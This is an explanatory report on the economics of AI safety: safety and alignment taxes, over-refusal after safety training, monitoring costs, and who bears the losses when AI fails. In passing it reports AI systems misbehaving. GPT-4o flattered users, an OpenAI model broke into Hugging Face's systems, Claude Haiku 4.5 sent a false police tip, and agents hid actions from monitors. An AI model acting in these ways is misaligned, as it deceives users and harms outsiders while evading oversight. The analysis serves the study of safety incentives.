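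Much of this loss came from the training method. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on refusals written by other models or people pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. They had a smaller reasoning model restate the refusals in its own words before training it on them. Its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original short refusals, but only to 48.7% with the restated ones. The share of safe responses was 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the restated versions. Restating a second set of refusals doubled accuracy without making the model less safe, but restating a third set raised it by only about three points.

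Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing the loss. Training changes a model in many small steps, each of which moves its internal settings in some direction. Sun and colleagues compute one direction that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, they replace the safety step with

*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ,

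which removes the part that would make reasoning worse. If reasoning improves towards the east, for instance, and the safety step goes three paces north and two west, the method keeps the three paces north and drops the two west. Because this protects reasoning only approximately, the steps have to be small.

One model trained this way scored 64.8% on tests of general ability, down from 65.5% before the training, while its average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. But it also refused 47.7% of harmless questions that superficially resembled harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22.3% but lowered scores on two safety tests by about three points. Harmless questions that look harmful are rare in ordinary use, so most customers would see far fewer refusals. However, Sun and colleagues' claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax depends on defining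 it as lost reasoning ability. If the definition includes usefulness, the tax remains substantial.

Safeguards reduce usefulness more for some customers than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* tested four models on harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with another AI model judging the answers. Safety training usually reduced usefulness more in the other languages than in English, and often gave their speakers weaker protection as well. Much of the loss came from answers with fewer practical details rather than from refusals. A provider that only counts refusals, or only tests in English, will therefore underestimate the loss.

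A provider can also change the text a model learns from during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the resulting model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Much of the difference remained after both models went through the same later training.

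Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Some losses were larger, including 11 points on each of two reasoning tests for the model trained on the documents throughout. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so they can't say how much of this was chance. The models were also far smaller than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task.

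### Saving expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks

Some safeguards, such as having several models check every step of an agent's work, cost far more than a filter. But a provider can limit the expense by using them only on dangerous tasks. If a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive and only 0.1% of tasks are dangerous enough to need it, the total bill rises by about 10% (0.1% × 99). The usual objection, that a provider that paid for such safeguards would lose customers to one that didn't, depends on the provider using them on every task.

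This is the same two-stage calculation as before, and it depends on how well the first stage recognises dangerous tasks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for finding them, in which Claude assesses each conversation for possible harm right after it responds. This costs little because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

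Wrongly flagging even 1% of harmless tasks would greatly raise costs, because almost all tasks are harmless. Suppose a company could recognise dangerous tasks this accurately before starting them. It would correctly flag 0.094% of all tasks (94% of the 0.1% that are dangerous) and wrongly flag another 0.999%. Giving all of these the expensive treatment would raise the bill by 108% instead of 10%, and over 90% of the extra money would be spent on harmless tasks.

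Adding a second check in the middle can remove much of this increase. If it cost as much as an ordinary task and cleared nine-tenths of the false alarms without missing any dangerous tasks, the total increase would fall to about 20%. But the first check would still miss 6% of the dangerous tasks. These might be the worst ones, since people who want help with a weapon have a reason to make their requests look ordinary. Tasks also have to be sorted before any harm happens, whereas Claude's self-assessment comes after the response.

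The 0.1% must also be a share of spending, not of tasks. Rebuilding a company's main database might be one task in a thousand but use 2% of its AI budget. Making that work 100 times as expensive would nearly triple the total bill.

Dangerous tasks are much easier to recognize when the danger comes from what the agent can do. A company can restrict permissions so that only one closely checked agent can make payments or change the main database, and the others must send it requests. This makes expensive safeguards practical against many accidents inside a company. It helps less with misuse, because a person can get instructions for a weapon from an ordinary conversation and use them where no provider has any control.

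### When a 1% cost is worth paying

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion a year on computing. A filter that adds 23.7% to that bill costs $237 million a year, and one that adds 1% costs $10 million. A provider that would run a filter anyway saves $227 million a year by switching to the cheaper one, while keeping a filter in place.

A provider with no filter doesn't cut its costs by adding one. Some safety training also makes a model more useful, but most customers wouldn't pay extra for a weapons filter. The provider benefits mainly by avoiding its own losses from a disaster. If a disaster would cost the provider $2 billion, the expensive filter would have to lower the yearly chance of one by about 12 percentage points to pay for itself, and the cheap filter by half a point.

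Suppose the cheap filter lowers the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, and a disaster would cost outsiders $100 billion. The filter is then worth $102 million a year to society, including $2 million to the provider. A provider that counted only its own losses would leave the filter out and save $8 million a year.

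## Do better-aligned models sell better?

Nearly all customers want a model that does what they ask, though few would pay extra for a weapons filter. Researchers also count teaching a model to follow requests as alignment work, and it can raise sales directly.

### Training on human preferences

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word on web pages, not to answer questions. When a user asked what a list in some code was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

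They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned from these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the first model answered new requests, the second scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this last step reinforcement learning from human feedback.

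The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The computing needed per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the preferred model needed less than a hundredth as much. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

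This looks like a win-win measure, since it made the product much better at a small cost. However, scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training.

The judges were hired contractors, not buyers, though most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that the better-aligned model is a better product, but only indirect evidence that it would sell better.

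The preference result is weaker evidence of a safer product. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The small model that beat GPT-3 in the preference test also did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

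By 2025, training of this kind was a routine part of product development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company updated ChatGPT's models, it rewarded answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its published rules of behaviour, and for pleasing users. OpenAI was therefore training for safety and popularity in the same run, and had to decide how much weight to give each.

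### Windfalls and negative taxes

Some people who work on AI safety call a measure like this an alignment windfall, because it helps with alignment in the long run and raises a company's profits within about a year. They argue that companies, especially start-ups, look for whatever pays soonest, so the way to get more safety is to find profitable safety measures and tell companies about them. Companies need to be told because they can only choose among the options they know, which was also Porter and van der Linde's premise. One proposed example is a research assistant that splits each question into small steps. Scientists will pay to be able to check the steps, which also show where the system went wrong.

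*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, describes the best imaginable outcome as a technique that guarantees safety and improves AI so much that every competitor has to adopt it. Its main example of a partial success is training from human feedback. All the leading developers adopted it, including some that seemed to care little about catastrophic risk, because models without it couldn't compete. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which such training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable. Refusal training has since made some reasoning models much less accurate, so not every kind of alignment training makes models more capable.

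One reader of the essay objected that the word "technique" covers two things. Suppose a provider could earn $10 million a year from an untrained model, $100 million from one trained to follow instructions, and $97 million from one also trained to refuse dangerous requests. Compared with the untrained model, the full training has a large negative tax. But compared with the model trained only to follow instructions, which the provider could sell instead, the refusals cost $3 million a year. So the commercial success of the full training isn't evidence that the refusals pay for themselves.

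Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave a safe version of some very powerful future system harder to build than a dangerous one. The essayists agreed, but replied that it would still be worth looking for a technique that made the safe version both possible and more capable. That is true, but nobody has shown that such a technique exists.

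### Selling safety tools

A company can also sell safety by itself, as a tool for people who use AI. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people and also builds tools for monitoring coding agents. Some tools can make money and also reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products*. Hobbhahn lists five fields where the incentives match well:

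- tools for building and running tests of models
- monitoring and control of agents
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- automated attacks that look for a model's weaknesses
- computer security

The case depends on safety measures carrying over from present systems to future ones, and from common problems to rare and extreme ones. Hobbhahn expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of today's, and so expects tools built now to still work on them. As an example of the second kind of transfer, a company that limits staff access to guard against a dishonest employee also limits what a misaligned agent using the same accounts can reach.

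Customers also give quick feedback, since a business runs out of money if it builds a tool nobody needs, while a research group can work on one for years. The market could be large, since computer security makes up about 5–10% of IT spending.

Hobbhahn thinks agent monitoring is the clearest case. Many companies want it, and a better method for catching one kind of failure often helps with others. But customers can reward a monitor only for the failures they see it catch. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 ordinary mistakes a year and deliberately hide something once a year. One monitor catches 95% of the mistakes but never the concealment, while another catches 94% of the mistakes and 90% of concealments. A customer who counts alerts will see about 950 a year from the first monitor and 941 from the second, and may well buy the first. Competition would then make monitors better at catching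 ordinary mistakes, which matters less for extreme risks than catching concealment.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that pursuing short-term profit can pull a company away from the core problem, and that much safety research would gain nothing from having to be profitable. Apollo has a stake in the argument, but the argument can be tested fairly by checking whether monitors that sell well also catch agents that testers have trained to hide things.

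### When users prefer flattery

Training on approval rewards answers that people like when they read them. If a rater doesn't notice a false statement, the model gets the same reward as for a true one. Buyers trying out a product have the same problem. They can reward a model for seeming to do what they want, and may not find out for months whether it did.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

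A modest change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up a share *w* of the total, the honest answer scores higher when

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*,

which is true when *w* is below one third. At 30%, training favours the honest answer. At 40%, it favours the flattering one.

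Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the tests was designed to detect flattery. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing it on Monday. User feedback contributed to that decision, so the market helped correct the mistake. But the model's flattery was unusually crude, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

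OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with harm that users eventually recognise, such as when someone quits a job on ChatGPT's encouragement and regrets it within a month. It may not help when ChatGPT confirms a mistaken belief, because the user may stay satisfied for years. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if even one in 10,000 had acted on bad encouragement, that would have been 50,000 people.

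OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. In September 2026, it shelved a model because of its alignment results.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Some customers see safeguards as a defect. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

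Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, Hegseth declared that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

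The government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Gellis and Masnick (2026), in *supply chain risk*, report that a federal court in California permanently blocked these measures in August, ruling that they violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on its own product (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon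 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

These limits mostly protect outsiders, such as people a surveillance system might watch. In the adoption test, *s* is negative for a safeguard like this, because the safeguard loses sales whether or not anything goes wrong. The September ruling also lets the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, so one customer's objection can reduce Anthropic's sales to others.

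The dispute is an extreme case. The California court treated the wider measures as punishment for criticising the government, so they don't show how an ordinary buyer reacts to a safeguard. But an ordinary buyer who dislikes a provider's limits is legally free to switch to a rival with looser ones.

Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A prospectus lists anything that might go badly wrong, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it does show that Anthropic considers its safety position a possible commercial cost as well as a selling point.

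### Fewer warnings, same danger?

Some people who expect AI to become far more dangerous doubt that profitable safety work lowers the final risk, even if it makes today's models safer. They made this argument in 2026, after the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. It has four steps:

1. Companies spend on safety until more spending would no longer pay.
2. Visible failures raise that level, because they alarm companies, the public and governments.
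3. Work that prevents visible failures therefore reduces the pressure for more safety, and the total effort drifts back to about where it would have been.
4. Once AI is able to escape human control, inadequate safety leads to catastrophe instead of another warning. What matters is how much safety exists by then, and preventing the earlier warnings may not have raised it.

They conclude that donors should avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They would rather fund policy campaigns, ambitious research with no commercial use, and ways of checking that countries keep to an AI treaty.

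The first step is right about work that replaces a company's own. In the earlier example of adversarial testing, a provider buys two rounds at $18,000 each and stops, because a third would save it only $10,000. If a charity pays for the first round, the provider buys only one more, and the model is no safer. But if the charity's researchers find a way to halve the price, the provider buys the third round for $9,000, and the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.5%. Research that makes safety cheaper can therefore raise the level of safety at which companies stop spending.

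The GPT-4o episode supports the second step, since an embarrassing failure led OpenAI to change its release process. It also casts some doubt on the third step. A test for flattery costs little to rerun once written, so part of the response can continue after the alarm fades. But the response can be narrow, and a test for flattery won't detect whether a model is hiding its aims.

The third and fourth steps depend mostly on whether today's tools will work on later systems, which is Hobbhahn's first kind of transfer. If the same monitoring would catch a small break-in now and a serious escape later, preventing the small incidents that serve as warnings also lowers the final risk. If it catches only clumsy failures, companies will pay to remove the visible part of the danger and leave the rest. Nobody can test this yet because the later systems don't exist, so the argument gives good reason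 to doubt that fewer incidents mean less danger but doesn't show that the work is useless.

Incidents that serve as warnings also harm people. Suppose a monitor would prevent an incident that costs outsiders $50 million, but the incident would make governments more likely to pass a law that prevents a $100 billion loss. Society would be better off without the monitor if the incident raised the chance of that law by more than 0.05 percentage points. That threshold is low, so the argument for leaving the monitor out isn't absurd. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and an alarmed government might pass a bad law instead. The argument's proponents mostly apply it to donors' choices, and they agree that companies will need strong controls once AI is capable of escaping.

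### What customers can observe

Economists sort a product's qualities into three kinds by when a buyer can judge them, and an AI model has all three. Buyers can check the first kind before paying and the second only through use. Most buyers can't judge the third kind, such as whether a mechanic's repair was necessary, even afterwards.

| When customers can judge it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Before buying | Whether the model follows instructions on sample tasks; how often it refuses them; what the contract forbids |
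| Only after use | How often it makes mistakes in the customer's own work; whether its agreeable advice was any good; whether an agent damages files |
| Never, in most cases | Whether it behaves the same when nobody is checking; whether its filter stops skilled attackers; what harm it helps other users do |

Competition should work best on the qualities that customers can check before they buy. These include refusals and contract limits, so competition doesn't always favour safety. A customer comparing two models on sample tasks will notice that one refuses more, but won't see what the refusals prevent.

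When a quality shows only with use, customers can reward it only if they notice failures, trace them to the model and are able to switch. They often miss rare faults. If a model does serious damage in one task out of 100,000, a customer who runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no damage that year. A provider whose customers run a billion tasks would have about 10,000 cases to find, if it looked for them. The provider could therefore know about a fault that few of its customers had seen, and it would have little commercial reason to tell the rest.

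Independent tests can let customers compare some of the qualities in the last row before they buy. The tests are useful only to the extent that a model behaves the same way in them as it does elsewhere. Customers also have to care about the results, and a company that uses a model to write advertisements gains almost nothing from knowing that the model's filter keeps other people from making weapons.

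## Who bears the losses when AI systems fail?

A failure that customers never notice can still cost a company money, through repairs, lawsuits or a fall in its share price. Other people bear the rest of the losses. In the adoption test, only the company's own losses give a profit-seeking company a reason to prevent a failure, so how the losses are divided matters as much as their total.

### What executives report

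The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these, 99% reported that their organisations had lost money to AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. The average loss was about $4.4 million, which is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for companies of this size.

Not all of these losses come from AI systems failing. The risks executives reported most often were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company can miss its climate target because its AI uses a lot of electricity, even if the AI works as intended. The survey also counted only companies' losses, so when a biased system rejects a good job applicant, the applicant's lost wages are not in the $4.4 million.

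Companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were 65% more likely to report better cost savings and 34% more likely to report better revenue growth. EY calls this a correlation, and it could arise even if monitoring saved nothing. Suppose half of all companies are well run, and 70% of these report savings, compared with 30% of the others, with or without monitoring. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies have monitoring, compared with 20% of the others. Then 62% of the companies with monitoring would report savings, compared with 38% of those without it, so the companies with monitoring would be 63% more likely to report savings.

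The answers are also self-reported. An executive who approved a monitoring system has a reason to believe it worked, and nobody checked the answers against the company's accounts. When EY asked the executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly, so many of them may not know what is saving their company money. EY also sells advice on AI governance. A company could learn more by installing monitoring in a random half of its offices and comparing the two groups' costs.

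### What a breach costs

Cost estimates go back further for data breaches than for AI failures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports a US average of about $11.5 million.

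IBM (2026) reported that breaches in which attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million. Most of these attacks involved AI-generated malware or deepfakes of real people. The victims paid for the misuse of someone else's AI, which they couldn't have prevented by testing their own chatbots.

More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in the surrounding systems, such as a compromised plug-in or a badly configured cloud service. The company using the AI can often fix these weaknesses. According to Claims Journal, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI.

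How strongly this supports access controls depends on how many companies without a breach also lack them. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies had an AI-related breach, and 92 of the 100 lacked the controls. If 92% of the other 900 also lacked them, a breach was equally likely with or without the controls. If only 60% did, a company without the controls was nearly seven times as likely to have a breach as a company with them.

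IBM also found that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security than at those that used none. This finding has the same weakness as EY's correlation, and IBM sells security tools. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether these tools make a breach less likely.

The average loss can also be very different from what most companies experience. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) cites a 2016 analysis by Sasha Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. A few huge losses pulled the average cost up to $6 million, but the median was only $170,000, about as much as a typical company spent on computer security in a year. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention should count those rare losses, but a manager who goes by what has happened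 to similar companies will usually have seen only the small ones. In IBM's study, about a third of organisations did not plan to spend more on security after a breach.

### Share prices after an incident

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so it can include costs that don't yet appear in the accounts, such as sales that will be lost when customers leave next year. Researchers estimate these costs by comparing the change in the share price after bad news with the change in the rest of the market. If the market rises by 1% and shares that normally move with it fall by 2%, the news cost shareholders about 3% of the value of their shares.

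In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy reduced share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

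We would expect that order if investors care mainly about paying customers. An inaccurate service hurts the people who buy it, while an unfair one often hurts people who aren't paying customers and so can't take their business elsewhere, such as applicants whom a bank's software has wrongly turned down for a loan. But Song and colleagues sorted the failures by type, not by who was harmed, and with only 120 failures, there are few of each type to compare.

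Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a far larger average loss of 21% of a company's market value after AI incidents. However, they studied only five companies, so one very large loss could account for most of the average. If four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average would be 21%. They also found that the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days, which suggests that shareholders in other banks bear some of the cost.

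Research on cyber incidents gives reason for caution about all these estimates. Maréchal and colleagues examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89%. The fall was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected two problems with the usual calculation, which had shown it to be highly significant. That calculation wrongly assumes that share prices are no more erratic than usual after an incident and that each company's price moves independently of the others.

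Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. This implies that the average company in the group was worth about $146 billion, so the dollar amount can't be used to estimate what a breach costs an ordinary business. In the health sector, incidents of all kinds reduced share prices by an average of 5.2%.

Investors may also mark down a company's shares for the risk of an AI failure before one happens. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared companies by their ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shares in low-rated companies returned 4 percentage points less than shares in high-rated ones, after adjustment for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The study left out technology companies, so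 it covered users of AI rather than its developers. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered most, and they mattered more at companies with greater exposure to AI.

If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, careful companies can raise money more cheaply, whether or not anything ever goes wrong. A company worth $10 billion would gain $400 million from a 4% rise in its value, which could pay for a great deal of monitoring. They explain the effect with a formula for a company's value,

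*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λ*),

where *π* is the company's expected yearly cash flow after expected losses from AI, *r* is the return investors would demand without the risk of an AI failure, and *λ* is the extra return they want for bearing that risk. If *r* is 8%, a 4% fall in value means that *λ* is about a third of a percentage point a year.

But over the next two years, among companies with high exposure to AI, the low-rated shares outperformed the high-rated ones by about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for bearing the risk, but a reward of a third of a percentage point a year would explain less than one point of the gap. Investors may have been too worried at first, or the low-rated companies may have done well for some other reason. The ratings also date from before ChatGPT and measure how a company treats data and people in general, so they can't show that investors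 would reward any particular AI safety measure.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

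Private individuals filed four more suits on the same day, with help from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which had already filed a dozen. The day before, a mother had filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

Nobody yet knows what these cases will cost OpenAI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

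In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media. If OpenAI thought it had a 10% chance of a settlement that large, its expected loss would be $1.8 billion. Protections for teenagers that halved that chance would then be worth up to $900 million to the company.

The states are relying heavily on consumer protection law, which punishes a company for misleading its customers. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, without making ChatGPT any safer. Florida's suit also accuses OpenAI of negligence and of breaking product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Those claims are harder to avoid by promising less because they depend more on how the company built and tested its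 product.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that in January Kentucky had become the first state to sue a company over harm from a chatbot.

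Character.AI blamed its shortage of cash on its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The filing also describes AI entertainment as costly to develop. The company's court papers don't go as far as saying that unsafe products bankrupted it. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasizes how fast the company was spending money.

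The company named both causes, and we don't know whether either alone would have been enough. The word "potential" also matters, because lawsuits can damage a company before it pays any compensation. Lawyers charge for their time, and investors hesitate to fund a business that may owe an unknown amount. A company that was already losing money would need new investment sooner than others and have more trouble getting it.

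### Harm that nobody traces to the company

Companies bore the losses described so far because somebody noticed a failure and connected it to them, but often nobody does. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that harm from AI can be diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and each of these makes the company responsible less likely to pay.

Harm is diffuse when many people each lose a little. Suppose landlords use the same pricing software, and it raises rents by $10 a month for a million tenants. Together they lose $120 million a year, but none of them would hire a lawyer over $120. A class action can combine small claims, but only after someone discovers that the software raised the rents.

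Lists of AI incidents probably miss most economic harm. The number of documented incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Wray (2026) cites in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports, added 148 incidents. Only five were in its category for economic harms, which includes rent-setting, the scoring of job applicants and layoffs. It seems more likely that people seldom recognise such harm as an incident than that it is rare, since rejected applicants, for example, rarely learn what software read their applications.

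Delay matters because companies discount later losses and may be gone by the time the harm appears. Character.AI's platform had been active for four years when the company filed for bankruptcy, so anyone whose injury took longer than that to appear would have had no financially healthy company to sue.

Losses are hardest to trace when several companies and countries are involved. A person who loses savings to a fraudulent message can't easily tell whether an AI wrote it, let alone which one. The fraudster, the AI provider and the victim might all be in different countries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that legal scholars and institutions have neglected the question of who should compensate the victims of AI, particularly when harm crosses borders.

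These obstacles compound. Suppose half of all victims realise that something has harmed them, 40% of those can trace it to the company, half of those sue and half of those win. Then only 5% of victims receive anything (50% × 40% × 50% × 50%). If their losses are typical, the company pays $5 for every $100 of harm.

An AI system's failure can harm outsiders who don't know who harmed them. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But if detectives had spent a week following it up, the city would have paid for their time, and the family of a murder victim might have waited longer for an answer.

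The police could not have known that Claude had sent the tip until Anthropic told them, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had found similar actions on other real websites. It published an account of them and stopped giving models live internet access in any of its internal evaluations. A company that counted only its legal liabilities would not have accepted the resulting bad publicity and slower research, because the incident had caused outsiders almost no loss.

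The case also suggests that monitoring doesn't always save money. A company that had never checked its records would have had no incident to report, no angry police department and no reason to restrict its tests. When a failure hurts only outsiders who can't trace it back to the company, monitoring can leave the company worse off even if it is free.

### Damage larger than the company

A victim who wins in court can still collect only what the company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it causes. The threat of being sued doesn't fully deter such a company.

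Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for people with claims against a failed AI company. Futurism reported that the start-up was once valued at a billion dollars. In December 2026, the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. If valid claims totaled $320 million and all the money from the sale went to the claimants, they would receive about ten cents on the dollar. They would probably get less, since bankruptcy lawyers and lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first.

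A large provider could have the same problem if it caused a catastrophe. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from AI policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company could pay at most 16% of the damage, even if it sold everything it had at full value. Ball concludes that the company has "little incentive" to prevent such an event if prevention is expensive now.

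The company still has some incentive to prevent this attack. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth $5 billion to society (0.1% of $5 trillion) and $800 million to the company (0.1% of $800 billion). The company would buy it for $500 million but not for $2 billion.

The limit on what a company can lose also affects which dangers it chooses to reduce. In the table, the same $800 billion company would have to pay for the damage it causes, up to the company's full value.

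| What the safeguard does | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of a $100 billion failure by 1 percentage point | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Lowers the chance of a $5 trillion failure by 0.1 points | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Halves the damage from a $5 trillion failure that has a 0.1% chance of happening | $2.5 billion | Nothing |

The company would choose the first safeguard, although it is worth the least to society. The company gains nothing from the last one because a $2.5 trillion failure would bankrupt it as surely as a $5 trillion one. A judgment-proof company therefore has some reason to prevent a catastrophe but no financial reason to prepare to limit one, for example by building a way to shut down every copy of a model quickly.

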